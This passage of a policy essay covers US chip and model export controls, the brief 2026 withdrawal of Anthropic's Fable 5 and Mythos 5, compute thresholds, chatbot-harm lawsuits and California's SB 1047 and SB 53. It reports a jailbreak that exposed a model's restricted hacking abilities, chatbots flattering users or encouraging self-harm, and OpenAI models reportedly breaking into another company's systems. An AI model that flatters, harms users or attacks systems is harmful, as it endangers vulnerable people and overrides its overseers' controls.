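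In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It is hard to tell how much of that lag is due to export controls. Money, talent and the early lead of American companies might account for much of it. The controls also had little time to work at first, because Chinese companies were still buying H800s legally until late 2023.

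Chinese developers can shorten the lag without more chips by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this with Claude. If distillation gives Chinese companies much of the benefit of American compute, a small lag doesn't prove that the chip controls have failed, but distillation does limit what the controls can achieve.

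### Did the controls make China more efficient?

Critics argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. The standard example is DeepSeek's V3, a model from December 2024 that competed with the best American ones. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with about 2,000 H800s. By the formula, training took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the compute at which the EU's stricter duties begin.

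The controls may have pushed DeepSeek to find these savings sooner, but developers want to train cheaply anyway. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though no export control limits its access to chips. Efficiency also doesn't remove the advantage of more compute. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters. If both sides become three times as efficient, the side with five times as many chips still has five times as much effective compute.

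A stronger version of the objection concerns the chip industry. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be creating demand that subsidies never could for chips from Huawei, its competitor Cambricon and others. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with worse hardware and unfamiliar software. Once it has to use a Chinese supplier's chips, its engineers find the faults, and the supplier gets revenue to fix them. Over time this could also weaken Nvidia's hold on developers, who have written most of their software for its chips.

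That is probably true to some extent. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and its government discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them, so Nvidia might have lost the market even without export controls. Chinese suppliers also have more orders than they can fill, so for now their sales are limited by factory capacity rather than demand. If the United States and its allies stopped restricting chipmaking machines, or China learned to build its own, the extra demand would matter much more. Castellano's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about the 2030s than as an explanation of the past four years.

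### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Chip controls take years to affect what a country's developers can build, but an export control on a model can affect its users the same day. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. By June it had released Fable 5 to the public and was planning to give Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, to invited organisations for defensive work. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos under that programme, according to Fortune (2026).

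At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The trigger seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could use one to reach the model's restricted hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It wrote that the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including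 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar ones without a jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a general way to defeat them.

Anthropic had a large commercial interest in getting the models back, and had filed confidentially to go public only weeks earlier. But by its account, the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had described the evidence only verbally, which made it hard for anyone to judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic did want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that required a transparent and fair process.

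On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Four days later he dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that a licence is "no longer required". Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

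The order was the only reason the public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic opposed the order, complied within hours and brought the model back as soon as it could. None of the employee protests since 2018 had such a fast or certain effect on a product. The order affected AI development much less, because Anthropic had already trained the models. Its foreign staff presumably had to stop using them for a while, which may have slowed some research.

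### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

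Using such a letter for an AI model was new, and it stretched the law in several ways. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier requirement this broad that was imposed on military intelligence grounds.

The harder problem is identifying what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Claude's users send prompts and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In June Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over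 remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

The government's best reply is that letting foreign developers use a model may amount to giving them the technology if they can copy much of the model's ability by collecting its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a finished program's original code, yet the regulations explicitly allow companies to share finished programs with foreigners in the United States.

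Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the requirement a week later, which left a court with less reason to decide the question. The diffusion rule would have given Commerce a firmer legal basis because it created a category of controlled items for model weights, but the administration had dropped that category along with the rest of the rule.

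Despite the legal doubts, BIS again treated remote access as an export in its November rule on renting chips. If courts reject that reading and Congress does not change the law, Chinese companies could go back to renting chips abroad.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a lighter approach. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" within 60 days. Under the order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

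1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered.
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

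The 30-day period was a compromise between the up to 90 days allowed in a May draft and the 14 that some people in the industry had wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security explains that a compulsory permit would need either the support of an existing law, and the order cites none, or a new law from Congress.

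OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch and a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

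The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both argued that this was in effect a licensing system. No rule required OpenAI to wait, but two weeks earlier the government had taken a competitor's best products off the market with one letter, and OpenAI had to assume the government could do the same again.

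That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, since the company also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk, so the June letter might have been another punishment. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as a sign that officials were applying a new policy to the whole industry. OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic can't fully explain the government's interest in model releases, though it might explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request.

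Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. In his Center for American Progress article, Conner argues that secrecy would let a president favour some companies or customers without anyone finding out. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to provide that power and to require disclosure and court review.

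The order has two further limits. A model becomes "covered" because of its cyber abilities, so the framework has no obvious way to catch one that is dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer shares its model with partners, so a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research has no such date to count from. Anthropic and OpenAI fear a loss of control during this kind of internal use.

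Withdrawal worked in June because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help with such models, but only at the right points, which no longer include the developer. Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to respond to a letter from Lutnick.

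### When better methods outrun the thresholds

Rules that use a compute threshold assume a more capable model needs more compute. The assumption has roughly held for any given training method, but methods keep improving. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ about 27 months later. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

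The best evidence that compute thresholds have already missed frontier models is Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of 2026's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside the scope of regulation. Regulators would want their rules to cover such an attack.

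Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the claim says only "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If they did, the threshold still covers the models that worry regulators most. McCandlish clarified, however, that his figures include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Anthropic had not simply moved the compute to a later stage.

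Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed California's law, but since June 2026 it has urged legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. The proposal may burden Anthropic less than that suggests, since it already publishes the sort of safety policies that such laws require. By the estimate above, the lower threshold would gain only a little over two years, and less if AI systems speed up the search for better methods.

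According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. That would be a serious problem for an international agreement that relied on monitoring large data centres. backslashN worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough, or might already be enough, to train dangerous models.

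Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish concluded that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. This demand helps explain why Chinese companies complain of a shortage even when they have enough chips for a large training run. It also suggests that controls on the total supply of chips will stay effective longer than thresholds for single models, as long as governments keep the controls in place. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, as well as the size of a training run. Officials would find capabilities and research speedups harder to measure than chips, and would have to rely more on what companies let them see.

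## Liability: lawsuits over chatbot harm

Export controls and compute thresholds require officials to decide in advance which chips or models are dangerous. Liability leaves more of that judgement to the company. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to look for precautions itself, including some that no regulator has thought of. Since 2024, bereaved families have been testing in American courts whether chatbot makers have to pay.

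### When a precaution pays for itself

The standard economic model of liability assumes that a company takes a precaution when it costs less than the damages the company expects to avoid. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. To society it is worth twice its cost:

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

But a company can't pay more than it has. If $20 billion would bankrupt it, the safeguard saves it much less:

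0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million

The company is $30 million better off if it skips the safeguard. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company had at least $50 billion to lose. Investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at far more than that, but the disaster could wipe out much of their value before a court could award any of it to the victims.

Liability works better for harms that are frequent and small relative to the company's size. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 20 users a year, each case costs its maker $5 million, and an age check costing $10 million a year would prevent four of them. The check saves $20 million, so the company installs it. If only one victim in four can prove the case, the check saves only $5 million and the company doesn't install it. Companies and courts also learn from frequent cases which precautions work. There may be no earlier cases to learn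 from before a catastrophe, and an extreme one could leave nobody to sue.

The legal standard also affects whether the company buys the safeguard. Suppose the chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1% without the safeguard and 0.9% with it. Under strict liability the company pays either way, so the safeguard still saves it only $20 million. Under a negligence standard, a company that has taken every reasonable precaution pays nothing. Skipping the safeguard then exposes it to a 1% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected cost of $200 million, so it would rather spend the $50 million. But negligence has this effect only if courts can tell which precautions were reasonable, and if victims don't have to prove that the missing one would have prevented the disaster, since in this example it would have prevented only one in ten.

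Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If the law made developers insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge a developer $100 million less for having the safeguard, so the developer would buy the safeguard. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect developers. A flat premium would weaken a developer's incentive to take care, because it would pay the same however careless it was.

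AI catastrophes are hard to price accurately because insurers have no record of past ones, and few insurers could pay a $100 billion claim. Nuclear power had a similar problem. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a major accident, but the law caps the total they owe, which leaves the worst accidents partly uncovered. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts instead add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could then cost a company far more than the damage done, though courts would have to change how they award punitive damages.

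### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. On 22 October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

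The defendants argued that the app was a service, to which product liability doesn't apply, and that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed in her *Order* (2025). At that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the app caused the death.

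Conway separated the app's design from what its characters said. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. But Garcia also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such defects. She also concluded that the company had a duty of care because it had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control.

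The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called her analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that it was wrong. The critics have a point that a chatbot's answers can inform and persuade as a book does. But a missing age check isn't speech, so much of Garcia's case might have survived even if the judge had ruled that the answers were.

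The ruling on Google matters for cases in which a chatbot company cannot pay damages. Google had supplied computing power, and Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated there. Conway allowed claims that Google was liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. The aiding and abetting claim required Garcia to show that Google actually knew the product was defective. Conway found that allegation plausible partly because Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its chatbot models and warned about them years earlier, though their warnings had not stopped the founders from leaving Google to build the app.

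These claims never went to trial. According to Moen's (2026) survey of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October. Her settlement was one of several that families reached with the same defendants. The terms aren't in the court file, so outsiders can't tell what Google paid or whether the companies promised to change anything.

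Character Technologies, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, three days before Garcia dropped her case. Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that Disney planned to buy some of the company's remaining assets. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The lawsuits were at most part of the cause, because the company had also lost its founders and dozens of other staff to Google in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, before Garcia sued. Later victims may be able to collect little from a bankrupt company, which gives them a reason to sue a wealthy supplier.

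### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that his parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. They claimed wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices.

Raine's family argued in part that a precaution would have cost OpenAI very little. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they alleged that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If that is right, OpenAI would only have had to pay to extend an existing system and accept that it would sometimes interrupt harmless conversations. OpenAI denied causing the death, arguing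 that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs alleged OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning prone to flatter users and agree with them. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined Raine with 11 other cases and paused them all until a new judge could take over. OpenAI had supported combining them, while Adam's father, Matthew Raine, had objected. Combining the cases avoids contradictory rulings, but it made the oldest case wait for the others.

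Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. They were still pending, and there was no verdict in the Raines' case. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

Later plaintiffs include people who never used the chatbot. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that the company had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI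 In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow was still disputing the company's free-speech defence in October 2026. Conway's ruling doesn't bind the judges in these cases, so each may decide the speech question differently.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public by calling its products safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can usually win a consumer-protection case without proving that the product caused a particular death, which is one of the hardest things for families to prove in their own cases.

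The states' evidence includes whistleblowers' warnings and OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research. If that failure costs OpenAI money, other companies may take more care to keep their promises, or they may make fewer of them.

### Did the lawsuits change the products?

Both companies changed their products soon after families sued, but reporters, regulators and legislators were pressing them at the same time.

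| Change | Date | Nearest lawsuit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI drops its rating as suitable from age 12 | By August 2024 | None yet; Garcia sues in October | Unclear |
| Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources | October 2024 | Same day as Garcia's suit | National press coverage |
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | 12 December 2024 | Three days after two Texas parents sue | Texas opens an investigation the same day |
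| OpenAI says parental controls are coming | 26 August 2025 | Same day as the Raines' suit | National press coverage |
| OpenAI launches parental controls | 29 September 2025 | About five weeks after the Raines' suit | Federal Trade Commission inquiry and Senate hearing that month |
| Character.AI says it will bar under-18s from open-ended chats | 29 October 2025 | A year after Garcia's suit | Senators had proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors the day before |

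The safeguards that Character.AI and OpenAI announced on the day they were sued are weaker evidence of the lawsuits' influence than they seem. Safeguards take more than a day to design, so both companies must already have been working on them. The lawsuits may have affected when the companies announced their plans, and perhaps how fast they finished them.

Early safeguards may not have worked, either. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI over conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or hurt themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that these conversations took place in 2025, after the company had announced its first two sets of protections. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026.

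The ban on open-ended chats for minors was Character.AI's biggest sacrifice, because it meant giving up some of the app's most devoted users. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. It had a legal reason not to mention the lawsuits, since plaintiffs might have treated mentioning them as an admission. By then it was also more likely to have to pay damages, because Conway had let Garcia's case go ahead five months earlier and more families had sued in September.

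Meta is a rough comparison. In October 2025 it announced parental controls for its AI characters, though no family had brought a case like Garcia's or Raine's against it. Reuters had published internal Meta rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, and senators had demanded answers. Meta was fighting many suits over social media, so it did face legal pressure, but its example suggests that press coverage and regulators could have produced parental controls without the chatbot suits.

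However, the lawsuits caused some of that other pressure. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Garcia (2025) testified before the Senate in September 2025. A complaint full of a child's messages gives reporters and officials something specific to act on, much as the leaked documents did at Microsoft. The suits probably changed these products more through the attention they drew than through damages.

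The changes may not last. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A verdict or a law would be harder to undo.

### New rules in Europe and proposals in the United States

The European Union has chosen to make product liability claims easier and to leave most other liability to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

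A new EU product liability directive addresses some of the same issues. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even when people use it over the internet, which settles for the EU a question that Conway answered only in part. Victims must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. The harm can be a medically recognised psychological injury. If a company refuses to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely true.

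These rules raise the chance that a victim can prove a case, which was the weak point in the age-check example. They do much less about catastrophes:

- Only people can claim, not companies, so a business that an AI agent hacked would need another law.
- The directive covers products on the market, so it misses a model that a developer uses only for its own research.
- A company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of frontier models could often make that argument, because even experts understand so little about how the models work.

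Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would let people, states and the federal government sue developers over defective design and failure to warn. It would also settle nationally that AI systems are products and stop companies from using their terms of service to escape liability.

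The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many suits over mistakes their AI makes when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. The bill addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating their own models. But a developer protected from suits over a flaw it has published would have less reason to fix it.

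Neither bill is designed for catastrophes, which California's vetoed SB 1047 had tried to address. Any bill that has not passed by January 2027, when the new Congress meets, must be reintroduced, and it will still face the dispute over strict liability for AI agents.

### Has liability changed how companies train frontier models?

The clearest candidate for a change prompted by the lawsuits is an update OpenAI made to ChatGPT's main model in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the model responds to people in distress, and that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65% to 80%. The update went beyond parental controls by changing the model's behaviour. But OpenAI already had reasons to work on the problem, because it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April, before any of these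 families sued.

There is no public evidence that liability has changed anything more fundamental, such as how large a model a company trains, which abilities it develops or when it starts. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a month after eight states sued it. Companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, so some influence could be hidden. OpenAI paused work in the summer of 2026 just after its models broke into another company's systems. It gave safety as its reason, but the break-in also created an obvious risk of being sued, and either concern would have led to the same decision.

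Lawsuits can also discourage restraint, and the antitrust suit over executives' calls for a slowdown might do so. Employees' research warnings helped keep Google as a defendant in Garcia's case, and other companies might respond by avoiding putting such warnings in writing.

Two arguments that no court has yet ruled on could tie liability more closely to how developers train and test their models. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases argue that ChatGPT's sycophancy, memory and imitation of human empathy are design defects. A company can add an age check without changing the model, but it has to change the training to make the model less sycophantic. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That claim concerns what a developer does before release, when most of the catastrophic risks that worry AI researchers would arise.

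## California's frontier AI bills: how insiders' disclosures entered law

California's legislature has passed two bills meant to make frontier AI companies plan for large-scale harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the weaker one, SB 53, in 2025. Former OpenAI employees campaigned for SB 1047, and parts of SB 53 deal with problems they had made public.

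### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have made developers:

- secure a model and be able to shut it down completely before they began training it;
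- assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor to check that they were complying;
- let employees report violations to the state without retaliation.

If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, its developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained on $100 million of compute, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

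OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. The US Chamber of Commerce, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor also opposed it. So did the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, it called some requirements technically infeasible and warned they would hurt startups and academics. Eight California members of Congress told Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic asked for changes, then concluded the bill was probably beneficial on balance.

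### The insiders' campaign and the veto

On 22 August 2024 two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* described the company's exit agreements and a major security breach. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised most of what the bill required, so the bill would mainly require it to prove that it was keeping those promises.

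About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in a statement on 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill. A week later, Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own.

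Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

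Experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto partly supported the objection about model size. In a passage quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, they warned that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. But the objection doesn't explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold and applied its main duties to fewer companies. The clearest difference between the two bills is that SB 53 demanded much less. The San Francisco Public Press attributes the veto to intense pressure from 165 opponents on the industry's side, which the employees' support did not outweigh.

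### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener began again with the part of the old bill that mattered most to the insiders. In April 2025, SB 53 contained only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Newsom's experts reported in June 2025 on how California should regulate frontier models, and in July Wiener added rules based on their recommendations. The final law places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must:

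1. Publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it.
2. Publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new frontier model.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.
4. Report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

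A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the penalties tied to harm. A requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 remained until September 2025, when Wiener removed it to placate opponents. The same round of amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

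The September amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections. The law now protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, but only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law does not protect leaks to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

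Contractors have no protection, although they often test models for dangerous behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though an employee can also sue. Safety staff can be protected before harm occurs, contrary to what the Public Press concluded, because they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk exists. But few employees could estimate whether a new kind of accident would kill 50 people or 40.

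### Which provisions answer the insiders' complaints?

Wiener introduced SB 1047 before the OpenAI resignations of spring 2024, so those departures did not start California's effort. The insiders' influence is easier to see in specific provisions of SB 53.

| What insiders disclosed or requested | What SB 53 does | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that stop staff from criticising the company | Bars developers from preventing protected reports | Strong: the bill's sponsors cited such contracts |
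| Whistleblower laws that miss legal but dangerous conduct | Protects some reports of catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken | Strong: the sponsors made the same argument |
| A request for an anonymous way to raise concerns | Requires an anonymous internal channel | Moderate: the sponsors also said several companies already had one |
| GPT-4's release in India against internal procedures | Makes large developers follow their published frameworks | Inferred |
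| A security breach at OpenAI | Requires incident reports, but covers stolen model weights only if someone is hurt | Inferred, and weak |

The sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They wrote to the Senate committee that broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements could keep AI employees from taking safety concerns to the government. They didn't name OpenAI, but its exit agreements were the best-known example. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) also connects the protections to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

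The link to the India release is less certain. Newsom's experts wanted to protect employees who report conduct that is risky but legal, and gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. Saunders and Kokotajlo had accused OpenAI of doing that ten months earlier. The experts may have had the case in mind, but the passage the Assembly committee quotes doesn't mention it.

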